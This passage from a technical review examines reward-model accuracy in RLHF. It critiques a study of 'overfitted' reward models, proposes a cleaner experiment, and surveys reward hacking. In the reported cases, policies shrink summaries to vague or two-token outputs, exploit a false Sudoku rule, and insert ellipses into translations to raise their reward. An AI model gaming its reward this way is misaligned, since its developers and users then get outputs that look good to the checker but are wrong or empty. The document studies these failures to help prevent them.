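The paper's best sign of overfitting is the wide spread of the completeness model's scores. According to the table of settings, these scores are normalized by subtracting a mean of −0.45 and dividing by a standard deviation of 8.3, then multiplied by 0.3. A standard deviation of 8.3 points is very large for a model trained on comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size between two answers implies 99.98% certainty about which one is preferred, but the completeness model is right only about 71% of the time. If answers to the same question really differ by that much, the model's held-out loss must be far worse than that of a coin toss. Part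 of the spread probably comes from some questions getting higher scores than others, which doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same question.

The same numbers create a problem for the completeness comparison, because the settings list only one mean and one standard deviation. If these applied to every checkpoint, an early one whose scores varied by one point would have given rewards that varied by 0.04, compared with 0.3 for the final model. The KL penalty would have outweighed such small rewards. The checkpoints would then have differed in reward strength as well as accuracy, although PPO's reward whitening, which rescales rewards to a standard spread, may have removed some of the difference.

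The remaining possible explanation is distribution shift. A reward model might improve on held-out answers from the original T5-large model while getting worse on the answers that a policy writes later. This could cause a real paradox, and the second link in the chain from over-training to worse answers depends on it. Testing this would require collecting human judgments of the trained policies' answers and checking each reward model checkpoint against them. Chen and colleagues did not do this, but they list reward model overfitting and its effect on out-of-distribution tasks as future work.

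The other version of the claim is that the policy overfits its reward model, which amounts to overoptimization. If that happened, the policy trained against the most accurate reward model should have moved too far from its starting point. It did for relevance, but for factuality and completeness it moved less far than the best policy. Divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization, but those two policies seem more likely to have learned too little than to have exploited their reward.

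### Scores from a nearly identical reward model

The evaluators have the same reported accuracy as the original QA-Feedback reward models of Wu and colleagues, to the last digit. They also have the same F1 scores:

| Task | Original reward model | Evaluator | Most accurate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69% |
| Factuality | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77% |
| Completeness | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70% |

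So the evaluators are almost certainly the original models, or copies trained in the same way. If so, they have the same architecture and training labels as the reward models under test, and are "independent" only in the sense that they are separate files.

The evaluators and the most accurate checkpoints may have been the same models. Their accuracies match in all three tasks if the evaluators' decimals are dropped rather than rounded. This could be a coincidence, since similar models trained on the same data should end up with similar accuracy. But if they are the same models, overfitting cannot explain the result. A policy trained directly on the score later used to evaluate it would have lost to a policy trained on a poorer approximation of that score. Errors in the reward model could not cause this, because an answer that exploited them would also have raised the evaluator's score.

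The cause would have to be how the policy learned. It may have improved too slowly, stopped too early, or become too specialized in its 3,853 training questions. Random variation between training runs may also have produced a worse policy.

If the evaluators were instead separate models with the same training, they would still share many errors with the most accurate checkpoints, which should favour the policies trained against those checkpoints. Those policies scored lower anyway, which would make the paradox harder to attribute to biased scoring. It wouldn't support the overfitting explanation, though, because an evaluator with the same errors is poorly suited to detecting a policy that exploits them.

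The evaluators are also imprecise. Since the factuality evaluator catches only about 70% of false sentences and wrongly flags about 20% of correct ones, a policy that corrects ten false sentences in every hundred gains about

$$10 \times (0.7 - 0.2) = 5$$

points. Real differences between policies shrink by half, while random variation between training runs remains. The factuality model also judges copied sentences better than paraphrases, so a policy that switched to copying could score higher without becoming any more accurate.

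Chen and colleagues used no human evaluation, which could have settled some of this. The agreement between people and reward models in the evaluation by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to trust the reward models as evaluators. However, all the policies in that comparison started from the same model, T5-large, and none had trained against a partially trained reward model.

### The highest of many noisy scores

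The paper plots its policies' performance as three-dimensional surfaces over reward-model accuracy and training steps but gives no table of scores, so readers can't look up how far the best policy was ahead of the one trained against the most accurate reward model. The settings list a single random seed, 42, and the surfaces have no error bars, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged three runs.

The plotted surfaces may be misleading. If all the checkpoints for a task came from one training run, each number of steps has exactly one accuracy. The tested combinations of steps and accuracy then lie along a curve, and the plotting software fills in the rest of the surface. A peak in the middle could include areas where nobody trained a policy.

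With a single seed, picking the highest score also tends to favour checkpoints of moderate accuracy. If ten checkpoints, ordered by accuracy, all trained equally good policies, their measured scores would still differ by chance. The most and least accurate checkpoints would each have a 10% chance of getting the top score, leaving an 80% chance that it went to one in between. An "optimum at moderate accuracy" is therefore the likely result when accuracy makes no difference.

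The same thing can happen when higher accuracy really is better. Suppose each checkpoint trains a policy 0.2 points better than the one before it, so that the most accurate is 1.8 points ahead of the least accurate. Let random variation between runs have a standard deviation of one point. The most accurate checkpoint then has the highest measured score only about 28% of the time. (One point is not a pessimistic assumption, given how much PPO's win rates varied between seeds in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues.)

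Chen and colleagues also assessed each policy at regular intervals and selected the top-performing instances. If they kept the best instance from each run, chance had more influence on which policy won. The later comparison of rewards has a related weakness. It compares a policy chosen for its high score with one chosen for the accuracy of its reward model, so luck is more likely to have raised the first policy's score than the second's.

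The best argument against chance is that the result recurred in all nine comparisons, across three tasks and three policy sizes. If the most accurate of the ten checkpoints had a 28% chance of winning each comparison, it would lose all nine only about 5% of the time. If all ten were equally good, it would lose all nine 39% of the time. The nine losses are therefore fairly good evidence against a steady advantage for higher accuracy, but they are compatible with performance that rises with accuracy at first and then levels off.

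The nine comparisons are also not fully independent, because the three policy sizes probably shared the same reward-model checkpoints and certainly shared the same evaluators. One checkpoint that suited the evaluators unusually well, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, could have produced the best policy at all three sizes. The experiment is therefore closer to three observations than to nine as evidence for a general claim about accuracy.

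Accuracy does matter at the low end, because factuality and relevance each dropped sharply when Wu and colleagues removed the corresponding reward model. A reward model trained for two steps is hardly more informative than none, so factuality and relevance must improve at some point as accuracy increases. The experiment gives some reason to think they fall again before accuracy reaches its maximum, but this is uncertain, and without the scores we cannot say by how much.

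### What later papers add

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment, though later papers cite it, including *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026).

Some later work supports the broader but weaker claim that the more accurate of two reward models doesn't always train the better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than a much less accurate one if the accurate model's scores barely differ among the policy's answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of a reward model's mistakes are harmless in policy training and others help.

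Neither explanation requires overfitting. The first paper also notes that policies are usually less able to exploit more accurate reward models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high accuracy itself causes overfitting. If the paradox is real, slow learning under the most accurate reward model seems to me a more likely cause than overfitting. It would also fit the smaller divergence of the factuality and completeness policies.

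The original experiment was also narrow, using one dataset, one reward-model architecture and policies with fewer than a billion parameters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest repeating the work with larger models such as Llama 2, which is several generations old as of 2026.

### An experiment that would isolate over-training

The accuracy experiment can't separate the effect of a reward model's accuracy from the effect of how many times it has processed the same labels, because both change during training. Accuracy rises and may later fall, so comparing equally accurate reward models from before and after the peak would help isolate the effect of over-training.

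For factuality, the procedure could start by training a reward model on the QA-Feedback labels until its held-out accuracy clearly declines. If accuracy never declines within 50 epochs, a higher learning rate or a smaller share of the labels should bring the decline forward. The researchers would then keep three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 74% | Still falling |
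| Peak | 78% | Near or somewhat past its minimum |
| Late | 74% | Far above its minimum |

The percentages are only illustrative. The early and late checkpoints should also flag about the same share of sentences. Otherwise, one checkpoint could encourage longer answers by flagging a smaller share.

Each checkpoint would train a separate policy, with the same relevance and completeness models. Repeating this with five separately trained factuality models, for 15 policies in total, would show whether a difference comes from over-training or from one unusual checkpoint. The researchers should set the comparison between early and late checkpoints in advance, so that nobody can choose the best performer after seeing the results. They should also compare the policies at several equal levels of divergence, because at a single stopping point one policy might be short of its peak and another past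 it.

People would then judge the answers, following the annotation procedure of Wu and colleagues with one change. The annotators should check the facts in irrelevant passages too, since otherwise a policy could hide its inventions in padding. The possible outcomes have fairly clear meanings:

| Factuality according to people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Late is worse than early | Over-training does damage that held-out accuracy misses |
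| Late equals early, and both are worse than peak | Lower accuracy does the damage, whatever its cause |
| Early is better than peak | The paradox is real, but over-training didn't cause it |
| All three are equal | Differences of this size in the reward model hardly matter |

The new human labels could also be used, without further annotation, to measure each reward model checkpoint's accuracy on the policy's own responses. If the late checkpoint matched the early one on the original held-out answers but was less accurate on the policy's responses, that would indicate that distribution shift caused the damage.

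Training a second policy on the late checkpoint's unrounded scores would test the effect of overconfidence, because those scores retain the checkpoint's exaggerated confidence. If only that policy got worse, developers could fix the problem by recalibrating the scores, without stopping reward-model training earlier.

Such an experiment would be affordable. A policy run took Wu and colleagues about 15 hours on two A100 GPUs, so 15 runs would take about 225 hours on the same hardware. Annotating 200 answers from each policy would require 3,000 annotations. At six minutes and $1.65 each (the 2023 price), these would take 300 hours and cost about $5,000, or somewhat more with the additional fact-checking. A parallel experiment on relevance would double the cost.

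## Does a reward model's test accuracy predict the policy it trains?

Test accuracy only roughly predicts how good the trained policy will be. It separates useless reward models from usable ones, but among usable ones, a more accurate model often doesn't produce a better policy. One reason is that accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Another is that developers usually measure accuracy on answers written by models other than the policy being trained.

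Developers often use test accuracy to decide when to stop training a reward model. If accuracy poorly predicts the policy's quality, over-training may lower it by a few points without harming the policy, and the policy could still get worse while accuracy holds steady.

### The same ranking with a different spread

Suppose the policy gives answer A to the Canadian question 30% of the time and answer B 70% of the time, and almost never produces a string of random words. Three reward models score these responses on the same scale, from −1 to 1:

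| Reward model | A, correct | B, wrong dates | Random words | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0021 | 10 |
| Inaccurate | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two answers that the policy samples:

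$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The narrow model is perfectly accurate, but most of the range of its scores separates sensible answers from random words, which the policy doesn't write. The last column assumes the simplest policy, with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty. The probability $p$ of answer A then rises at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the gap between the scores of A and B. With a tenth of the gap, the policy takes ten times as long to reach any given $p$. The inaccurate model trains the policy fastest, even though it scores random words above B.

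So a less accurate reward model can be the better teacher even when no reward model has overfitted. Razin and colleagues prove a general version in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. For any target gain, the time that the policy needs to reach it is at least of the order of

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The bound leaves out a factor that depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the length of the answers and the network. It holds for the proxy reward and for the true reward. Going from the wide model to the narrow one divides the variance by 100, which raises the bound by a factor of about 4.6. The actual slowdown in the example is larger.

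The proof starts from the softmax, which turns a language model's logits into probabilities. The derivative of expected reward with respect to one answer's logit is that answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. When reward variance is low, likely answers have rewards near the average, and any answers with rewards far from it are unlikely, so the gradient is almost zero. The higher-order derivatives also shrink with the variance, which keeps the gradient small for a long time during training.

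A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but trains the policy quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above everything else, which works only if the starting policy already writes that answer reasonably often. A third theorem shows that the best reward model can differ between policies. A reward model that separates bad answers from mediocre ones, but not mediocre from excellent ones, would suit a weak policy but leave a strong one with almost nothing to learn from.

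The last two theorems apply only to the simplest kind of policy, and all three assume exact gradients. Some training algorithms also weaken the effect. GRPO usually divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would give A and B nearly the same training signal under all three models in the table. That division also magnifies small errors in the narrow model's scores. In best-of-n, the spread of scores doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

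### What happened with a real policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters and UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with ranked responses. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training prompts had on-policy responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking, and then put all the models' scores on a common scale.

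| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

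Each reward model trained the policy for six epochs, in three separate runs. The perfectly accurate model with shrunken gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. That advantage disappeared with more training, as the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. The more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

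Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The artificial sixth model strongly influences these figures and makes accuracy look worse than it is. Reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in exactly the same order, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It does show that deliberately reducing reward variance can have a large effect.

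The last column is more worrying for developers because picking the trained model with the highest UltraFeedback accuracy would have meant choosing the one that was worst at ranking the policy's own responses. Reward models that scored well on UltraFeedback but ranked the policy's responses poorly produced poor policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

Spread and accuracy both appear in a formula from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the average of any feature $f$ of the policy's responses changes by approximately

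$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(f, r),$$

where the covariance is over responses to the same prompt. If $f$ is the reward itself, the covariance is the reward variance, which is why variance predicts how fast the proxy reward rises. If $f$ is the gold reward $g$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \rho\, \sigma_g\, \sigma_r.$$

The true gain depends on the spread of the scores, $\sigma_r$, multiplied by their correlation with the gold reward, $\rho$. Accuracy on the policy's responses is a rough substitute for $\rho$ but does not measure $\sigma_r$. This is consistent with another result from the Pythia experiment, in which an average of reward variance and accuracy correlated with the gain in gold reward at 0.94, more strongly than either did alone.

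### Rewards with only two values

The argument works less well for the factuality and relevance rewards in QA-Feedback. Each sentence earns either +0.5 or −0.5 for factuality, so a reward model can't rank true sentences above false ones by a tiny margin. The variance is low only if nearly all the policy's sentences get the same score. If that score is +0.5 and the reward model is accurate, few errors remain to correct.

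Mistakes can even increase the variance of such a reward while making it less useful. Suppose 25% of the policy's sentences are false. The second row uses the error rates estimated earlier for the factuality model, which flags about 72% of false sentences and 20% of correct ones:

| Factuality model | Share of sentences flagged | Reward variance | Covariance with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 25% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
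| With the estimated error rates | 33% | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The less accurate model has the higher variance, but by the covariance formula it improves factuality only about half as fast. Reward variance also doesn't explain the overall results of the QA-Feedback accuracy experiment well, since the winning reward models there didn't always give the more variable rewards.

Over-training is unlikely to cause the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe, because overconfidence widens the gaps between scores, which raises the variance. In the earlier table, the score gap grew from 1.39 to 4.60, which alone would multiply the variance by 11. But over-training could slow learning if it gave a few unusual responses extreme scores and developers then rescaled all the scores to a standard range. The scores of ordinary answers would then be close together, like those of A and B under the narrow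 model.

### Nine reward models, almost the same policy

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of the policies they trained, on a larger scale. They used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against each of 17 reward models, with prompts from the Tulu mix and a KL coefficient of 0.05. They averaged each policy's results over nine standard tests, on which the starting policy scored 54.1. For the best-of-16 column, the starting policy generated 16 answers to each prompt in a different set of tests, and each reward model selected one.

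| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| The same, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained only on the Skywork mix | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

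In the first group, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but PPO results differ by only 1.2. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.6, produced the best policy. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. Adding the three reward models trained on reversed preferences raises the correlation to 0.88. The benchmark can identify a reward model that prefers bad answers, but above a score of about 50, a higher score does little to predict how well the policy will perform.

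One comparison within the first group comes close to a test of over-training. Two of its reward models share a starting model, data and learning rate, the highest one tried, and differ in training length:

| Epochs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model trained for longer was clearly worse on the benchmark and at choosing among 16 answers, but its PPO policy scored only half a point lower. That difference could easily be chance, since two other reward models in the group have identical listed settings and their policies differ by 0.8 points.

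This is some evidence that a moderately damaged reward model can still train a good policy, but the study's design may hide damage. Malik and colleagues tried several settings for each policy and kept the best intermediate checkpoint. This measures peak performance and omits any later decline, so two reward models could get the same result even if one led to much worse overoptimization after the peak. Averaging over nine tests can also hide a loss of factuality in long answers.

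The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and did best in best-of-16 sampling, but their PPO policies barely improved on the starting policy. Changing the KL coefficient didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share its lineage with the policy. The two lineages, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, come from the same pretrained Llama model. The experiment included only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so it doesn't show what happens when the reward model comes from a different model family.

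It isn't clear why lineage mattered so much. In a separate test in the same paper, reward models slightly favoured text from their own base model, but this effect seems too small to explain a loss of four to six points. Low reward variance could also explain the loss, but the paper doesn't report variance. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama policies against public reward models from the Llama and Gemma families, and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. Training against the reward model with the highest reward variance increased that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

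Best-of-16 results were far more predictable. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated with them at 0.87. Of the benchmark's categories, factuality had the highest correlation. Focus, the category closest to relevance, correlated less, but none of the downstream tests directly measured whether answers stay on topic.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two reward models with the same accuracy can also rank answers by different features. This is hard to detect in a model that outputs one number, but a generative reward model writes an assessment of two answers before choosing the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) used these assessments to check the reasons as well as the verdict.

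A generative reward model might prefer answer A to answer B because A "reads more smoothly", when A is actually better because B has the wrong dates. An accuracy test counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained with the reward model may learn to write smoothly and still get dates wrong. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and judge whether the reward model's explanation contained the decisive reasons. Their fidelity score is the share of comparisons in which both the verdict and the explanation are right.

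They used two public models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as reward models for a Qwen3-8B policy:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong explanation | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Fidelity score | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| Policy's average over eight tests | Kept improving | Collapsed |

HelpSteer3 is a collection of human preferences with written comments. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, so the training curve did not show that one policy was getting worse.

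Lai and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of their reward models with the average results of the policies. On HelpSteer3, policy results had a correlation of 0.366 with accuracy and 0.947 with the fidelity score. Two other benchmarks gave a similar contrast. This is limited evidence against accuracy, because the comparison covers only seven reward models, whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lie between 72.9% and 76.3%. RRM-32B also has a large effect on the result. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy therefore predicted policy results fairly well in the ordinary cases, but it did not reveal the one serious failure, RRM-32B, which is the kind of case a developer most needs to detect.

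The fidelity score also needs more testing. Two of the seven reward models had trained on a closely related score, and a language model both wrote the reference explanations and graded the answers. A model's written explanation may also differ from what determined its verdict.

Further training on verdicts alone raised the HelpSteer3 accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with a wrong explanation also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The resulting policy was hardly better, scoring 59.4 against 59.1. Training a reward model for longer could therefore make it rely more on superficial features even while its accuracy improves. The experiment covers only generative reward models, so for ordinary reward models this is only a possibility.

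A reward model's accuracy can better predict a policy's performance when the benchmark tests the quality the policy is supposed to gain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained policies with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested the policies' knowledge of different cultures. Accuracy on a benchmark about ten cultures explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report that their benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts the quality of personalized answers better than earlier benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO.

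For factuality, the relevant measure is how accurately a reward model distinguishes true answers from false ones, preferably in answers like the policy's own. Overall accuracy is a sensible first filter. A 20-point difference almost certainly matters when some of the models score near or below chance, but a difference of two or three points between good models is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

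### Testing on the policy's own answers

The most direct warning comes from having people judge pairs of the policy's own answers and checking how often the reward model agrees. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap like the 7.3 points between Razin and colleagues' best and worst trained reward models on the policy's responses.

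Developers need to repeat the test as the policy changes. Answer C, the padded one with invented cabinet posts, appeared in only one pair in 500 from the starting policy, so a test of 400 pairs would probably include it once or not at all. After optimization raised C's share to 33%, more than 40% of pairs would compare it with A, and the reward model would get all of them wrong.

There is a trap when the reward model judges only one quality, such as factuality. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that testing it against overall success can make a perfect model look useless. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is both factual and relevant. The test statistic is the AUC, the probability that a random successful answer scores above a random failed one. If $q$ is the share of failed answers that are factual but irrelevant, then

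$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with answers that contain factual errors, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares them with answers that are factual but irrelevant. A perfect factuality model has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$. It can't distinguish factual but irrelevant answers from successes, so $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$ and its AUC is $1 - q/2$. As the policy becomes more factual, most of the remaining failures are irrelevant answers, so $q$ approaches one and the AUC falls towards 0.5, the value for random scores.

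Cieślak and Łubiński observed this with a checker for answer format on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, the AUC of a perfect checker fell from 0.922 to 0.519. Retraining the checker on overall success in response can make it worse. In a separate experiment on heart-signal software, such retraining lowered a checker's ability to detect its own kind of failure from a perfect 1.000 to between 0.52 and 0.91. These checkers were small and tested clear-cut rules, so the size of the drop may not carry over to language-model reward models.

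The solution is to test a factuality reward model on factual errors and a relevance reward model on irrelevant passages. If the current policy makes too few errors of one kind, the test set should include errors of that kind from earlier policies.

### Cheaper warning signs

Best-of-n curves test a reward model without training a policy. People judge only the answers that the reward model scores highest among the starting policy's first 10, 100 or 1,000. If the quality of these answers falls as $n$ grows, the reward model overrates some bad answers. A rising curve is weaker evidence that the reward model will train a good policy, because best-of-16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, and no value of $n$ tests answers that the starting policy almost never writes. The Llama-based reward models did best in best-of-16 but trained some of the weakest PPO policies.

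Calibration can reveal over-training before accuracy changes, but the experiments described here don't test whether it predicts policy quality. The "Ties" category of RewardBench 2 tests a similar property with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above a wrong answer. If it scores "red" much higher than "green", the policy gains reward by always saying "red", which makes its answers less varied but no more correct.

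Researchers can use a second reward model to monitor training continuously. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between their proxy reward and the average score of two stronger reward models. The gap was about 0.7 standard deviations in policies that had trained for several hundred steps. A widening gap is a reason to have people read the answers, but a constant gap is less informative because a second reward model trained on similar data may overrate the same answers.

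### Forecasting the effect of longer training

The covariance formula also allows a test before any policy training. If a developer replaces one reward model with another, the change in a feature should be proportional to its covariance with the *change* in score. Wang and colleagues study deliberate edits to a reward model, but the same calculation could compare an early and a late checkpoint from one training run. Take four answers that the current policy gives to one question:

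| Answer | False statements | Early score | Late score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |

Both checkpoints rank every true answer above every false one, so they are equally accurate at telling the two apart. But scores rose most for the false answers between the early checkpoint and the late one. The covariance between false statements and the change in score is +0.2, so a policy trained against the late checkpoint should initially make more false statements than one trained against the early checkpoint. A real test would average this covariance over many questions.

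Wang and colleagues tested such forecasts in 54 training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and fixed every forecast before the runs began. The edits to the reward model changed how much it valued features such as headers, lists and closing summaries. The forecasts were consistent across starting policies for 20 changes, and they gave the right direction for all 20. They also ranked the edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward, and this ranking closely matched the actual one over the first 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94).

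By step 200, the ranking of these artificial edits had reversed, but the ranking of three real reward-model upgrades held. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance from a later policy's answers, the incentive had sometimes grown or changed sign. A developer who compares two checkpoints this way would therefore need to repeat the calculation during training, each time with new answers and new factuality labels.

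## How do factuality and relevance fail when a policy exploits its reward?

When a reward checks only whether statements are true, the policy can often raise it fastest by stating less. The policy tends to write more when the reward imitates people's overall preferences, and some of the extra text doesn't help answer the question. The trade-offs in QA-Feedback suggested both problems, and experiments on summaries, translations and chatbots show them more starkly. These experiments show how much can go wrong without over-training the reward model, but they can't show what over-training adds because none of them varied how long the reward model trained.

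### Summaries that shrink until nothing in them can be false

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a policy to summarize news articles without adding anything the articles don't support. The reward came from an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text logically supports another. The policy was T5-large, which had first been trained on human-written summaries.

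The summaries quickly became shorter, and numbers disappeared from them. A passage about Canada in 1920 that supports "Meighen succeeded Borden in July 1920" also supports "Canada changed prime ministers", which leaves out two names and a date, any of which the policy might have got wrong. If the policy gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a summary with five details is entirely correct 59% of the time, and a summary with one detail 90% of the time. A reward for being entirely correct therefore favours cutting details, even if the entailment model never makes a mistake.

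The likely cause is that the reward had no term for how informative a summary was. Over-training is an unlikely explanation because the entailment models reached 87% to 91% accuracy on held-out examples, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that each makes different mistakes. Each ensemble had five members, which either came from separate pretraining runs with different random seeds or shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind helped much for these summaries. Policies trained against the individual members all learned to write short summaries, and so did the policy trained against the ensemble. They suspect that short summaries are such a simple way to get a high score that every model rewards them. An ensemble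 can average out errors that its members don't share, but an entailment model makes no error when it accepts a vague, true summary.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme case. The policy's task was to write one summary that every article in a cluster supports. The reward was a classifier trained on human judgments of whether an article supports a summary, with 79% accuracy on its development set. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long.

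Pang and colleagues blame a gap in the training data. The shortest summary in the classifier's training set was seven tokens long, so nothing determined how it should score anything shorter. This is probably only part of the explanation. They concede that an article can technically support a nearly empty summary. If annotators had judged two-token summaries only on whether the article supported them, they might have approved many, and those labels would have supported the same high scores. More data would have helped only if the annotators had also judged whether the summary was informative.

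### Accurate reward models with one false rule

Labelling mistakes are hard to distinguish from gaps in the data in real text, so Pang and colleagues built three versions of a Sudoku task, each with one deliberate flaw. The policy receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid and fills in the rest. The reward model, a small classifier, estimates the probability that the finished grid is valid. A simple program can check the grid, so the true quality of every output is known.

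| Flaw in the reward model's data | Reward model's test accuracy | Average reward during policy training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of a million grids wrongly labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | About 0.96 | About 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

(The figures for policy training in the second row cover only the first 1,500 steps.)

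In the first version, the mislabelled grids made up one example in 2,000. But no other grid in the data ended in 7, so a final 7 predicted the label "valid" perfectly. The reward model accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. During reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. A policy that imitated the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

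Held-out loss would not have exposed this fault. The test grids came from the same source and carried the same labelling mistake, so a reward model that had learned the false rule predicted their labels better than one that had not. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss therefore does not protect against a mistake that labelers make consistently. In the three-armed bandit of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the misleading result arose by chance, so new comparisons would usually contradict it.

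Stopping training earlier might still have helped, though Pang and colleagues didn't test this. A rule that applies to one example in 2,000 may take longer to learn than patterns that appear in every grid, much as arm 3 needed hundreds of passes to overtake arm 1.

The second version had correct labels, but checking the last nine cells for repeats was almost enough to tell valid grids from invalid ones in the data. Training therefore did little to make the reward model look beyond this shortcut. The policy learned to avoid those repeats. Of its grids without such repeats, 92.8% were still wrong, and these wrong grids earned an average reward of 0.98.

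In the third version, the reward model was trained only on grids that ended in 1. It accepted just one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number.

Pang and colleagues found similar failures with real human labels. Experts had marked the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and a reward model learned to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. As training continued, the policy put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations.

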